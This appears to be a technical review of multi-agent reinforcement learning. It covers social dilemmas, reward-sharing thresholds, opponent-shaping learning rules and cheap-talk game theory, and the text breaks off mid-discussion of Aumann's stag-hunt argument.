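# Individual and joint reward in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and whether learned communication changes the trade-off

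## Background: agents that learn for their own reward in a shared world

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in an environment they share. Each agent usually has its own reward and learns to maximize it. What is best for one agent may not be best for the group, and many researchers have studied how large this gap gets and what might close it. One possible way to close it is to let the agents send each other messages, if they learn to use them for the group's benefit.

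In single-agent reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, receives a number called the reward, and then faces a new state. Its policy assigns a probability to each action for each possible observation, and it learns by adjusting this policy to collect more reward over time. Later rewards normally count for less. A reward $t$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The agent's return is the discounted sum of its rewards over an episode, which is one play of the game from start to finish.

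### One world, many rewards

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, which game theorists call a stochastic game. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines it by $N$ agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function and one reward function per agent. At every step, all agents act at once. Their joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$ and the current state $s$ determine the reward $r_i(s, a)$ of each agent $i$ and the probabilities of the next state. One agent's action can therefore change another's reward immediately, and it can also change the state in which the other has to act later. In many of the experiments, each agent sees only part of the state, such as a window of the map around its own position.

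Write $\pi_i$ for the policy of agent $i$, $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone else, and

$$V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \, r_i(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

for the expected return of agent $i$. The individual objective and the group optimum are then

$$\text{agent } i:\ \max_{\pi_i} V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \qquad\qquad \text{group:}\ \max_{\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N).$$

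The group's expression adds up every agent's reward to give the joint reward, which many papers call collective reward or social welfare. It also varies all the policies together, whereas agent $i$ can vary only its own. An agent that learns for its own reward might therefore ignore harm to others. It might also fail to reach an outcome it would itself prefer, because two agents would have to change their policies at the same time.

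Most agents in this literature are independent learners. Each updates its policy from its own experience and treats the others as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that this treatment is exact while the others keep their policies fixed but fails once they also learn, because the same action in the same state then has different consequences at different stages of training.

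The kind of problem the agents face depends on how their reward functions are related. If they all share one reward, the two objectives above coincide, but the agents still have to coordinate and work out credit, because they cannot tell from a single number which of them earned it. If the rewards always sum to zero, as in chess, nothing the agents do changes the joint reward. Mixed-motive games lie between these cases, with agents whose interests partly agree and partly conflict. Garrido-Merchán puts every market and every system whose agents have separate owners in this category. The rest of this report is about mixed-motive games because maximizing individual reward in them may not maximize joint reward.

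Designers sometimes give every agent the joint reward, but this has drawbacks. Du and colleagues point out that individual rewards are easier to learn from. A shared reward can also lead to the lazy agent problem, in which an agent receives credit for work that others did and learns to do little. It also requires each agent to see the rewards the others receive, which is a lot to assume when the agents belong to different people.

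### Nash equilibrium and the social dilemma

A set of policies $(\pi_1^*, \dots, \pi_N^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its own expected return by changing its policy while the others keep theirs:

$$V_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \ge V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every policy } \pi_i.$$

Independent learners may not reach a Nash equilibrium, but if they do, none has a reason to leave it, because no agent can increase its own expected reward by changing its policy alone. The group might still gain if several agents changed their policies together.

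The simplest games in which that gap opens have two players, one step and two actions, "cooperate" and "defect". Four payoffs describe them. Each player gets $R$ (reward) if both cooperate and $P$ (punishment) if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets $S$ (the sucker's payoff) and the defector gets $T$ (temptation). Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call such a game a social dilemma when four conditions hold:

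1. $R > P$: both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. $R > S$: a player prefers mutual cooperation to cooperating alone.
3. $2R > T + S$: mutual cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting and being exploited.
4. $T > R$ (greed) or $P > S$ (fear), or both.

Under the third condition, the pair earns more when both cooperate ($2R$) than when one exploits the other ($T + S$). Together with the first condition, this means that mutual cooperation maximizes joint reward. The fourth condition gives players a reason to defect anyway. Under greed, a player does better by defecting when its partner cooperates, and under fear, when its partner defects.

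Three standard games differ in which of the two motives is present. The payoffs here are those that Leibo and colleagues use.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T > R) | Fear (P > S) | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | yes | yes | both defect |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | no | yes | both cooperate; both defect |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | yes | no | one cooperates, the other defects |

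In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting against a cooperator raises their own reward by 1 and lowers the partner's by 3, so joint reward drops from 6 to 4. The partner then also gains by defecting, which leaves the pair with a joint reward of 2. Defecting is the better reply to either choice in this game, but in the Stag Hunt it is the better reply only to a defector. Mutual cooperation in the Stag Hunt, which gives a joint reward of 8, is therefore already an equilibrium, and players miss it because they doubt each other. This fear is a different obstacle from the greed in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so there is no reason to expect messages to work equally well against both.

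### Cooperation as a policy

Few real dilemmas come down to a single choice. Overfishing, for example, results from many decisions over a season, and no single cast of the net counts as defection. Leibo and colleagues therefore extended the definition to Markov games. They take one set of policies that counts as cooperating and a separate set that counts as defecting, let policies from these sets play whole episodes against each other, and average the returns to get a two-by-two table of long-run payoffs. The Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if the table's $R$, $S$, $T$ and $P$ satisfy the four conditions. In their fruit-gathering game, most of the dilemmas they measured had the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

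Cooperativeness in such a game comes in degrees, so experimenters have to choose where to divide cooperation from defection. In the fruit-gathering game, they measured how often an agent fired a beam that temporarily removes its rival. They classed policies below one threshold as cooperative, those above a second, higher threshold as defecting, and those in between as neither. They then measured the dilemma on a chosen sample of policies, and a different sample could in principle give a different payoff table.

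With $N > 2$ agents, a payoff table becomes unwieldy. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) replaces it with a Schelling diagram, which plots the average payoff $c(k)$ to an agent that cooperates and $d(k)$ to one that defects when $k$ of the other agents cooperate. The conditions carry over almost directly. Full cooperation must beat full defection, $c(N-1) > d(0)$, and must beat cooperating alone, $c(N-1) > c(0)$. Fear means that $d(k) > c(k)$ when few others cooperate, and greed means that the same inequality holds when many do.

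This version has no counterpart to condition 3. In a game with many agents, the highest joint reward may therefore come from a division of roles in which some agents give up reward and others benefit, so the outcome where everyone cooperates may not be the one that maximizes joint reward.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues built two such games, and many later experiments use them or close variants. Both games place five agents on a two-dimensional grid, and each agent sees a 15-by-15 window of the map. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. Agents can also fine each other with a beam, and a hit takes 1 from the sender's reward and 50 from the target's. Each hit therefore lowers the joint reward by 51, the value of 51 apples, so a group that keeps order through fines loses a lot of joint reward in doing so.

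Cleanup is a public goods game, in which an agent gives up reward to provide something all can use. Apples grow in a field watered by a distant river. At each step, waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until it covers 40 per cent of the water. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and stop growing when it reaches that limit. Each episode starts with waste at the limit, so no agent can eat until at least one cleans. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent at the river is not picking apples. An agent therefore earns most by staying in the field while others clean, but if every agent does this, no apples grow and they all get zero reward.

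In Harvest, the agents share a stock of apples that regrows without any work from them, at a rate that depends on how many apples are left nearby. An empty spot with three or more apples within two steps regrows with probability 0.05 per step, or after 20 steps on average. The probability falls to 0.02 with two apples nearby and to 0.005 with one, an average wait of 200 steps in a 1,000-step episode. With none nearby it is zero, so an emptied patch stays bare until the next episode. An agent that takes the last apple of a patch gets a reward of 1 immediately, but the whole group loses the patch. If the agent leaves the apple, another agent may simply take it.

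*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) uses a commons game similar to Harvest, but its beam removes the target from play for 25 steps and imposes no fine. Joint rewards from the two games are therefore not comparable.

In both Cleanup and Harvest, the selfish act benefits the agent immediately and harms the group later. Hughes and colleagues call such dilemmas intertemporal. To check that the games were social dilemmas, they trained groups in which some agents could not pick apples in sparse areas of Harvest or could not clean in Cleanup. In Cleanup, they also added a small share of group reward to keep the remaining agents cleaning. The resulting Schelling diagrams satisfied the conditions for a social dilemma.

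### Three terms for messages

In cheap talk, sending a message does not lower the sender's payoff, the message binds nobody, and the receiver cannot check whether it is true. Garrido-Merchán formalizes the first two properties. Agents send messages that everyone sees, then play the original game with payoffs that do not depend on the messages.

A learned channel lets agents send symbols that have no meaning at the start. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical design. At each step every agent picks one symbol from a small vocabulary (nine symbols in the best setting for Cleanup, seven for Harvest), and at the next step every other agent receives all the symbols as an extra input. The program doesn't link any symbol to apples or waste, so any such link must come from training. No reward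 depends on the message itself, so an agent that trains only on its own game reward can learn to send useful symbols only indirectly, when a symbol changes what receivers do and their actions then change the sender's reward.

Jaques and colleagues describe this channel as cheap talk, meaning that the messages don't directly affect payoffs. Most learned channels are cheap talk, but a channel is learned only if the agents develop the meanings of its messages while learning the task. Two language models that exchange English sentences before a Prisoner's Dilemma are using cheap talk but not a learned channel, because they already share the meanings of the sentences.

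A binding message changes the game because it commits the sender or moves reward. Suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma in the table announces, "If I defect while you cooperate, I will pay you 2." As cheap talk, the announcement leaves all four payoffs unchanged. If the environment enforces the same announcement, $T$ falls from 4 to 2 and $S$ rises from 0 to 2. Against a cooperator, cooperating now earns 3 and defecting earns 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. Cooperating is therefore the better reply in both cases, and the game is no longer a dilemma. An experiment in which messages carry payments or enforceable promises is thus evidence about changed payoffs as much as about communication, and its results do not transfer to channels that only carry symbols.

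### Joint reward and how it is shared

Joint reward is the usual measure of a group's performance, though its scale varies between papers. Perolat and colleagues sum each agent's undiscounted rewards over an episode and divide the group's total by the number of steps, while other papers report the plain total. The agents usually maximise a discounted sum, so the measure is close to what they learn from but not identical to it.

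Joint reward can also be high when individual agents do badly. Jaques and colleagues trained agents on their own reward plus a weighted share of everybody else's, and joint reward went up. Yet in Cleanup, across all the settings they tried, every solution with a joint reward above 20 left at least one agent with a return of zero or less. In Harvest, a run could score very well because one agent had failed to learn to pick apples, which left more for the others and reduced depletion of the stock. They excluded such runs from their results.

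For this reason many papers report equality beside the total. The common measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. With $R_i$ now standing for the total reward of agent $i$ in an episode, $\bar{R}$ for the average of these totals, and the sum taking each pair of agents once,

$$G = \frac{1}{N^2 \bar{R}} \sum_{i<j} |R_i - R_j|,$$

and equality is $1 - G$. Suppose five agents earn 100 between them. If each gets 20, $G$ is 0. If one gets everything, $G$ is 0.8, the most it can be with five agents and no negative returns. Fines can push an agent's return below zero, and then the coefficient can exceed 1 and loses its plain meaning, which is worth remembering in games where one hit costs 50.

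Equality cannot replace total reward as a measure either. In a common-pool experiment with an artificial allocator, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) notes that the Gini coefficient $G$ was lowest after welfare had collapsed, because nobody got anything. Jaques and colleagues combine the two measures by multiplying joint reward by $1 - G$. This is useful for ranking methods, but it assumes one particular trade-off between total reward and equality, so reporting both numbers seems safer.

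Both formulas sum over only the $N$ agents in the game. If two pricing programs learn to keep prices high together, their joint reward rises, while their customers, who are not in the sum, pay more. In this literature, "good for all" means good for all the players. Whether such an outcome is also good for anyone else depends on what the game leaves out.

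## Theory: why separate reward maximisation can miss the best joint outcome

A game with one decision per agent is enough to show how agents that each learn well can do badly together. In the donation game, two agents each decide whether to help the other. Helping costs the helper $c = 1$ and gives the other agent $b = 3$. The table gives the row agent's reward first:

| | Other helps | Other does not help |
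|---|---|---|
| **Agent helps** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Agent does not help** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

With $R = 2$, $S = -1$, $T = 3$ and $P = 0$, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Joint reward is 4 if both agents help, 2 if one does and 0 if neither does. Each agent that helps therefore adds 2 to the joint reward, whatever the other agent does.

### Two slopes with opposite signs

Let agent 1 help with probability $p$ and agent 2 with probability $q$. Their expected rewards are $V_1 = 3q - p$ and $V_2 = 3p - q$, which sum to $2p + 2q$. An independent learner that follows the gradient moves $p$ in whichever direction raises its own expected reward, and here

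$$\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial p} = -1, \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial (V_1 + V_2)}{\partial p} = +2.$$

Neither slope depends on $p$ or $q$, so agent 1 learns not to help from any starting point and with any partner. Its help adds 3 to agent 2's reward, which agent 1 does not learn from.

Suppose both agents start by helping with probability 0.9 and lower this by 0.1 at every update. Each agent gains 0.1 from its own change and loses 0.3 from its partner's, so its expected reward falls by 0.2 per update. After nine updates it has fallen from 1.8 to 0, even though each of the agent's own changes would have raised its reward if its partner had not changed too.

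Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013) proved in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* that if both players in a two-player, two-action game follow their own gradients in very small steps, their average payoffs approach those of some Nash equilibrium, even if their policies never settle. If both gradients are constant, as in the donation game, the policies do settle at an equilibrium. The proof assumes that each player knows the payoffs and sees the other's probabilities, which is more information than most learning agents have. Still, it suggests that poor optimization doesn't cause the bad outcome in the donation game. The game's only equilibrium is bad for both players, and better optimizers would only reach it sooner.

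### How much weight on the other's reward is enough

Now let agent 1 learn from $r_1 + w r_2$, its own reward plus a weight $w$ on the other's. The slope becomes

$$-c + wb = -1 + 3w,$$

which is positive when $w > c/b = 1/3$. An agent that values the other's reward at slightly more than a third of its own will learn to help, again regardless of what the other does. At exactly one third it is indifferent.

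In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) measure the same thing on a different scale. They add $\alpha$ times the joint reward to every player's payoff, so that agent 1 maximizes $r_1 + \alpha(r_1 + r_2)$. The selfishness level of a game is the smallest $\alpha$ at which some outcome with the highest joint reward becomes a Nash equilibrium. In the donation game, the slope is now $-1 + 2\alpha$, so the selfishness level is 1/2.

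The two figures agree, because

$$r_1 + \alpha(r_1 + r_2) = (1 + \alpha)\left[r_1 + \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\, r_2\right],$$

and multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change which action is best. Setting $\alpha = 1/2$ gives a weight of $\frac{1/2}{3/2} = 1/3$ on the other's reward.

For $n$ players, where one act of help gives $b$ to each of the others, Apt and Schäfer derive a level of $c/(b(n-1)-c)$. With five players and the same $b$ and $c$, that is 1/11, since each act of help does four times as much good. In a public goods game, where contributions go into a pot that is multiplied and then divided equally, the level instead rises with group size. If the multiplier is 2, it is 1/2 with four players and 4/5 with ten. So whether a bigger group makes the dilemma worse depends on whether each agent's benefit shrinks as more agents share it. Cleanup is probably closer to the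 public goods game, since an apple that one agent eats is gone for the rest.

The selfishness level is a poor guide to how much reward the group loses. In one of Apt and Schäfer's examples, a commons, each agent takes a share $s_i$ of a resource and receives $s_i(1 - \sum_j s_j)$. With two agents, taking 1/4 each is best for the pair. An agent that takes 0.26 instead gains 0.0024, while the total falls by only 0.0001, and the ratio of gain to loss grows without limit as the extra amount shrinks. The selfishness level is therefore infinite, which means that the agents don't reach the exact optimum at any finite $\alpha$. Yet when both are purely selfish, they take 1/3 each and still get 89 per cent of the best total, and with $\alpha = 1$ they get 98 per cent.

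### The same threshold in Markov games

A Markov game with learned policies has no formula to differentiate, so the threshold must be found by experiment. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* builds on a measure for one-step games that the same four researchers introduced in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023). Each agent keeps a share $s$ of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest $s$ at which every agent still prefers to cooperate. Unlike with the selfishness level, a low value means a severe dilemma.

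| Measure | Agent 1 maximizes | Helping pays when | Donation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the other | $r_1 + w r_2$ | $w > c/b$ | 1/3 |
| Selfishness level | $r_1 + \alpha(r_1 + r_2)$ | $\alpha > c/(b-c)$ | 1/2 |
| Self-interest level | $s r_1 + (1-s) r_2$ | $s < b/(b+c)$ | 3/4 |

Players may give away more of their rewards than necessary if they must divide what they give equally among the others. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* reports that in two three-player Prisoner's Dilemmas, players who share equally can keep at most 3/5 of their rewards. If they can choose how much each other player receives, the maximum rises to 3/4 in the cyclical game but stays at 3/5 in the symmetrical one.

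*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates the level for seven-agent versions of Harvest and Cleanup. Agents first trained on their own rewards alone, then continued training from those selfish policies as $s$ was lowered in stages. The estimate is the largest $s$ at which the joint reward was not statistically worse than the best measured. It lies between 0.29 and 0.33 in Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Cleanup. In terms of the weight $w$, an agent has to value each other agent's reward at between a third and two fifths of its own in Harvest, and between two fifths and a half in Cleanup.

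In Harvest, mean joint reward rises sharply across the threshold, from 295 at $s = 0.33$ to 540 at $s = 0.29$. In Cleanup, it rises only from 4,173 to 4,613. With five training runs per setting and a lenient significance test, that threshold could easily move.

These estimates also rest on a stricter criterion than Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level, which requires only that the best outcome be an equilibrium. Willis and colleagues looked for the point at which agents that had already learned to be selfish would stop being selfish. Agents that had previously trained only alone learned to cooperate even at a slightly higher $s$, though more slowly. The estimate therefore depends on the learning algorithm and its starting point as well as on the game.

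### When the best outcome is already an equilibrium

In a Stag Hunt, an agent should aim for the joint optimum only if it is confident enough that its partner will too. Suppose two hunters get 4 each if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 0. (Two agents that both defect therefore get 3 each here, compared with 1 each in the Stag Hunt tabulated earlier.) Hunting the stag together gives a joint reward of 8 and is an equilibrium, so the selfishness level is 0.

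If agent 1 expects its partner to hunt the stag with probability $q$, its expected reward is $4q$ for hunting the stag and 3 for hunting a hare. It should therefore hunt the stag only if $q > 3/4$. It is also an equilibrium for both agents to hunt hares, which gives a joint reward of 6.

Unlike the loss in the donation game, missing the stag is a failure of coordination, since both agents prefer the same outcome and each needs only enough confidence in the other. Independent learners have no reason to start with that confidence. By the formula of Singh and colleagues, the slope of agent 1's reward with respect to its probability $p$ of hunting the stag is $4q - 3$, and the slope of agent 2's reward with respect to its own probability $q$ is $4p - 3$. It follows that the two learners reach the stag only if their starting probabilities sum to more than 3/2. Agents that start by choosing each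 action with equal probability therefore end up hunting hares. If each starting probability is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the learners reach the stag one time in eight.

Garrido-Merchán lists as a known result that noisy independent learning selects the risk-dominant equilibrium rather than the one with the highest payoff. In a symmetric two-by-two game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better against a partner that chooses at random. Here that action is hunting hare, which earns 3 on average against such a partner, while hunting stag earns 2.

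Giving both agents the joint reward makes the good outcome easier to reach but doesn't guarantee it. The slope becomes $8q - 3$, so the probability an agent must place on the other hunting the stag drops from 3/4 to 3/8. The share of random starts that lead to the stag rises from 1/8 to 23/32, or about 72 per cent. In the remaining 28 per cent, the agents still settle on hares even though they share the same reward, because neither can do better by switching alone. Apt and Schäfer give a coordination game in which a bad equilibrium also survives for this reason, at every $\alpha$.

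### Moving targets and hidden credit

Learning itself creates two further obstacles, and neither needs any conflict between the agents.

One reason is non-stationarity, which means that each agent's environment changes as the others learn. In the Stag Hunt, an agent whose partner hunts the stag 90 per cent of the time learns that hunting the stag is worth 3.6 on average. If the partner then drops to 50 per cent, the average falls to 2, and the agent's past experience leads it to the wrong action until its estimate catches up.

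Agents that explore independently can also fail to learn the better joint outcome. Suppose both agents hunt hares and each independently tries the stag in one round out of ten. An agent that tries the stag is alone nine times out of ten, so the stag earns it 0.4 on average, compared with 3 for the hare, and it learns to stop trying. To discover that both could do better, the agents would have to try the stag in the same round, which happens in only one round out of a hundred.

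None of this explains the loss in the donation game, where the slope is −1 whatever the partner does. Agents would therefore stop helping even if their environment were stationary.

The other obstacle is credit assignment, which means working out how much each agent's action contributed to the shared reward. With a shared reward in the donation game, an agent receives 2 whether it helps and its partner refuses or it refuses and its partner helps. Helping still raises the reward on average, but this is harder to detect with more agents. With 101 agents, each of which helps one other agent in half of all rounds at the same cost and benefit, an agent's own help adds 2 to the joint reward, while the choices of the other 100 make that reward vary with a standard deviation of 10. To estimate the effect of its own help with a standard error of 1, an agent needs about 400 rounds, compared with about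 four when there are only two agents.

The weight on others' rewards can therefore be too high as well as too low. Willis and colleagues found that agents performed best in both games when they kept as much of their own reward as the threshold allows, and suggest that the stronger individual signal makes credit assignment easier. The evidence is thin, since the differences between the threshold and lower values of $s$ were within the noise in their staged training.

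Agents can also fail to learn that an action will benefit them later. Willis and colleagues tested a third game, in which five agents eat mushrooms of several colours. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it, and a green one gives 2 divided among all five, or 0.4 each. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones earns more in the end because the others later eat green ones too. The game is therefore not a social dilemma, although the immediate rewards make it look like one. Agents that trained with all five present from the start ate almost nothing but red, which lowered their own reward. Agents that trained alone first, with others joining one at a time, learned to eat green. Low joint reward therefore does not prove that a game is a social dilemma, because the agents may have failed to learn what was good for them.

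### Repetition

The donation game looks different when the same two agents play it repeatedly and can remember what happened. Suppose a reward in the next round counts $\gamma$ times as much as one now, and both agents use a trigger strategy: help as long as both have always helped, and otherwise never help again. An agent that keeps helping earns $b - c = 2$ in every round. If it refuses once, it earns $b = 3$ immediately and nothing afterwards. Helping is at least as good when

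$$\frac{b - c}{1 - \gamma} \ge b, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad \gamma \ge \frac{c}{b} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Each agent's threat to stop helping if the other stops is credible, because once neither helps, neither gains by starting again alone. The threat works only if the game is open-ended. If both agents know which round is the last, neither has a reason to help in that round. That removes the reason to help in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

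The threshold $c/b$ is the same as the one for the weight $w$ because $\gamma$ scales the benefit $b$ just as $w$ does. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, helping in the first round and then copying the agent's previous action. Helping once now reduces the agent's reward by $c$ and brings back $b$ one round later, which is worth $\gamma b$ today. The agent therefore gains by helping when $\gamma b > c$, even if it gives no weight to the partner's reward.

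Repeating the game adds good equilibria but doesn't remove the bad one, since never helping is still the best reply to a partner that never helps. If the agents choose between the trigger strategy and never helping, with $\gamma = 0.96$, two trigger players earn 50 each over the whole game. A trigger player loses 1 against a partner that never helps, while that partner gains 3. If neither ever helps, both get 0. These are the payoffs of a Stag Hunt in which the trigger strategy is the better choice even if the partner is unlikely to use it, as long as the probability is above 1/48.

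Even so, independent learners usually fail to cooperate. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with $\gamma = 0.96$. The payoffs are those of a donation game with $b = 2$ and $c = 1$, with 2 subtracted from each, so mutual help gives −1 per round and mutual refusal gives −2. Each agent could react to both players' last moves. Over 50 training runs, ordinary gradient learners averaged −1.98 per round, which is about 2 per cent of the way from mutual refusal to mutual help.

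This probably happens because the agents adjust their probabilities a little at a time rather than choosing between whole strategies, and they start from random policies that hardly respond to what the partner did. Each agent's partner looks only at the agent's last move. Let $\rho$ be the amount by which the agent's help raises the chance that the partner helps in the next round. If the agent's later moves stay the same, one extra act of help changes its return by $-c + \gamma \rho b$, which with these payoffs is positive only if $\rho$ exceeds 0.52. Few random policies respond that strongly, so both agents learn to refuse before either has learned to reciprocate.

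### Learning that anticipates the other's learning

Foerster and colleagues designed a learning rule, LOLA, to get past this. It is the best-known form of opponent shaping, in which an agent takes into account how its own policy will affect what the other agent learns. An ordinary learner with policy parameters $\theta_1$ climbs the gradient of $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$. A LOLA learner assumes that its partner is about to take an ordinary learning step $\Delta\theta_2 = \eta \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and climbs $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2)$ instead. To a first approximation, this adds a term to its update that is proportional to

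$$\left(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1\right)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta_1} \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2.$$

The left-hand factor is how much agent 1 gains when agent 2 changes its policy. The right-hand factor is how agent 1's policy changes the direction in which agent 2 learns. In the one-shot donation game, agent 2's slope is always −1. Agent 1 cannot change it, so the term is zero and a LOLA learner learns not to help, just as any other learner would. In the repeated game, agent 1 can make helping profitable for agent 2 by helping only when agent 2 has helped, and the extra term pushes agent 1 towards doing so.

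Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, about 94 per cent of the possible gain, and their policies matched tit-for-tat in 81 per cent of cases. When the agents had to estimate gradients from sampled play, the average was −1.17. Each agent received only its own reward. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) notes that the tit-for-tat result is for tabular policies, which store a separate probability for each situation.

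Adopting the rule also increased an agent's own reward in these experiments. Against an ordinary learner, a LOLA agent earned −1.28, compared with −1.99 for another ordinary learner. Against a LOLA agent, a second LOLA agent earned −1.04, compared with −1.54 for an ordinary learner. Foerster and colleagues also found that a more elaborate version, which assumes its partner uses LOLA, did no better than the basic one. They did not test opponents that search more widely for ways to exploit LOLA.

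The main LOLA results assume that each agent can read the other's policy parameters, access that agents with different owners would rarely have. LOLA was tested in the Coin Game, a two-player grid world where an agent loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA agents with this access picked up coins of their own colour about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for agents that had to infer the other's policy from its behaviour. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour.

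Reciprocity also becomes harder with more than two agents. In Cleanup, an agent that stops cleaning the river to punish one free rider reduces the supply of apples for everyone, including those who were doing their share. And because each agent sees only part of the map, it may not know who stopped cleaning.

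## Theory: what costless messages can and cannot change

Suppose that before the two agents in the donation game decide whether to help, each sends the other a message, which is one symbol from a fixed set. Helping still lowers the helper's reward by 1 and raises the other agent's by 3. The rewards depend only on who helps, not on which symbols were sent, so the messages are cheap talk.

### One-shot dilemmas

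Let $q$ be the probability that an agent's partner helps after a given pair of messages. The agent's expected reward is $3q - 1$ if it helps and $3q$ if it doesn't. Messages can change $q$, but not helping always earns 1 more. So in equilibrium, neither agent helps after any messages they actually send, and both get 0, as they did without the channel.

An agent would gain from a message that made its partner help. Such a message exists only if the partner helps more often after some symbols than after others, but the partner loses 1 unit of reward each time it helps. A partner that learns from its own reward will therefore stop helping, and then no symbol works better than any other.

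The same proof covers every one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting earns $T - R$ more against a cooperator and $P - S$ more against a defector, so on average it earns

$$q(T - R) + (1 - q)(P - S)$$

more, which is positive for every $q$. A larger vocabulary or several rounds of talk make no difference. In the donation game, messages are also useless to agents that care enough about each other, since an agent that puts a weight above 1/3 on its partner's reward helps without any message.

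### Choosing between equilibria

In the Stag Hunt from the previous section, two agents that hunt the stag together get 4 each, a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other does, and a lone stag hunter gets 0. Suppose one of the symbols is called "stag", and each agent sends it, then hunts the stag if both sent it and a hare otherwise. Each gets 4. An agent that sends another symbol, or that sends "stag" and then hunts a hare, gets 3. The rule is therefore an equilibrium in which the agents use messages to reach the better outcome.

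If an agent is unsure what its partner will do, a message can change the agent's action only by changing that belief. Hunting the stag is the better choice only if the partner will do the same with probability above 3/4. Suppose the agent starts at 1/2, and every partner that intends to hunt the stag says "stag". If a share $\beta$ of those that intend to hunt hares also say "stag", hearing it raises the agent's belief to $1/(1 + \beta)$. This exceeds 3/4 only if $\beta$ is below 1/3, so the message can persuade the agent to hunt the stag only if fewer than a third of hare hunters also send it.

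Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that players may have an incentive to say "stag" even when they intend to hunt the hare. In the usual version of his example, two stag hunters get 9 each, a lone stag hunter gets 0, and a hare hunter gets 8 if the other hunts the stag and 7 if not. A player that has decided to hunt the hare still prefers that its partner hunt the stag, so it says "stag" too. Then $\beta = 1$ and the listener learns nothing. In Aumann's words, an agreement to hunt the stag "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, 2000).

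The objection depends on the payoffs. In the 4-3-0 game, a hare hunter gets 3 whatever its partner does, so it has no reason to lie or to tell the truth. In the Stag Hunt that Leibo and colleagues use, a hare hunter gets 3 beside a stag hunter and 1 beside another hare hunter, so it gains 2 from a lie that its partner believes. A hare hunter has a reason to tell the truth only if $P > T$, meaning that it does better beside another hare hunter than beside a stag hunter.

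A statement is self-committing if the sender wants to carry it out once the receiver believes it, and self-signalling if the sender wants the receiver to believe it only when it is true. In Aumann's game, "I will hunt the stag" is self-committing, because a sender who is believed gets 9 by hunting the stag and 8 by not doing so, but it is not self-signalling. Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, reports that Joseph Farrell thought a self-committing statement should be believed, while Aumann required both properties.

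*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) rejects both the view that talk generally leads to efficient outcomes and the view that it is never credible. *Pre-play Communications and Credibility*, the working-paper version of Charness's article, reports that Farrell and Rabin accept Aumann's logic about his game but suspect that talk will produce the efficient outcome anyway.

Aumann's argument is strongest if the player has already decided to hunt the hare when it speaks. If it decides only after both have said "stag", and it expects the other to keep its word, hunting the stag is better by 1. Experiments with people partly support both views. In *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, talk moved pairs towards the better equilibrium, but less reliably with payoffs like Aumann's.

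An independent learner adjusts what it sends and what it hunts at the same time. In a game like Aumann's, sending "stag" raises the sender's reward whenever the receiver responds by hunting the stag, whichever animal the sender hunts. During training, the word will therefore probably stop indicating what the sender will hunt. This is harmless if both agents already hunt the stag by then, but otherwise they may settle on hares.

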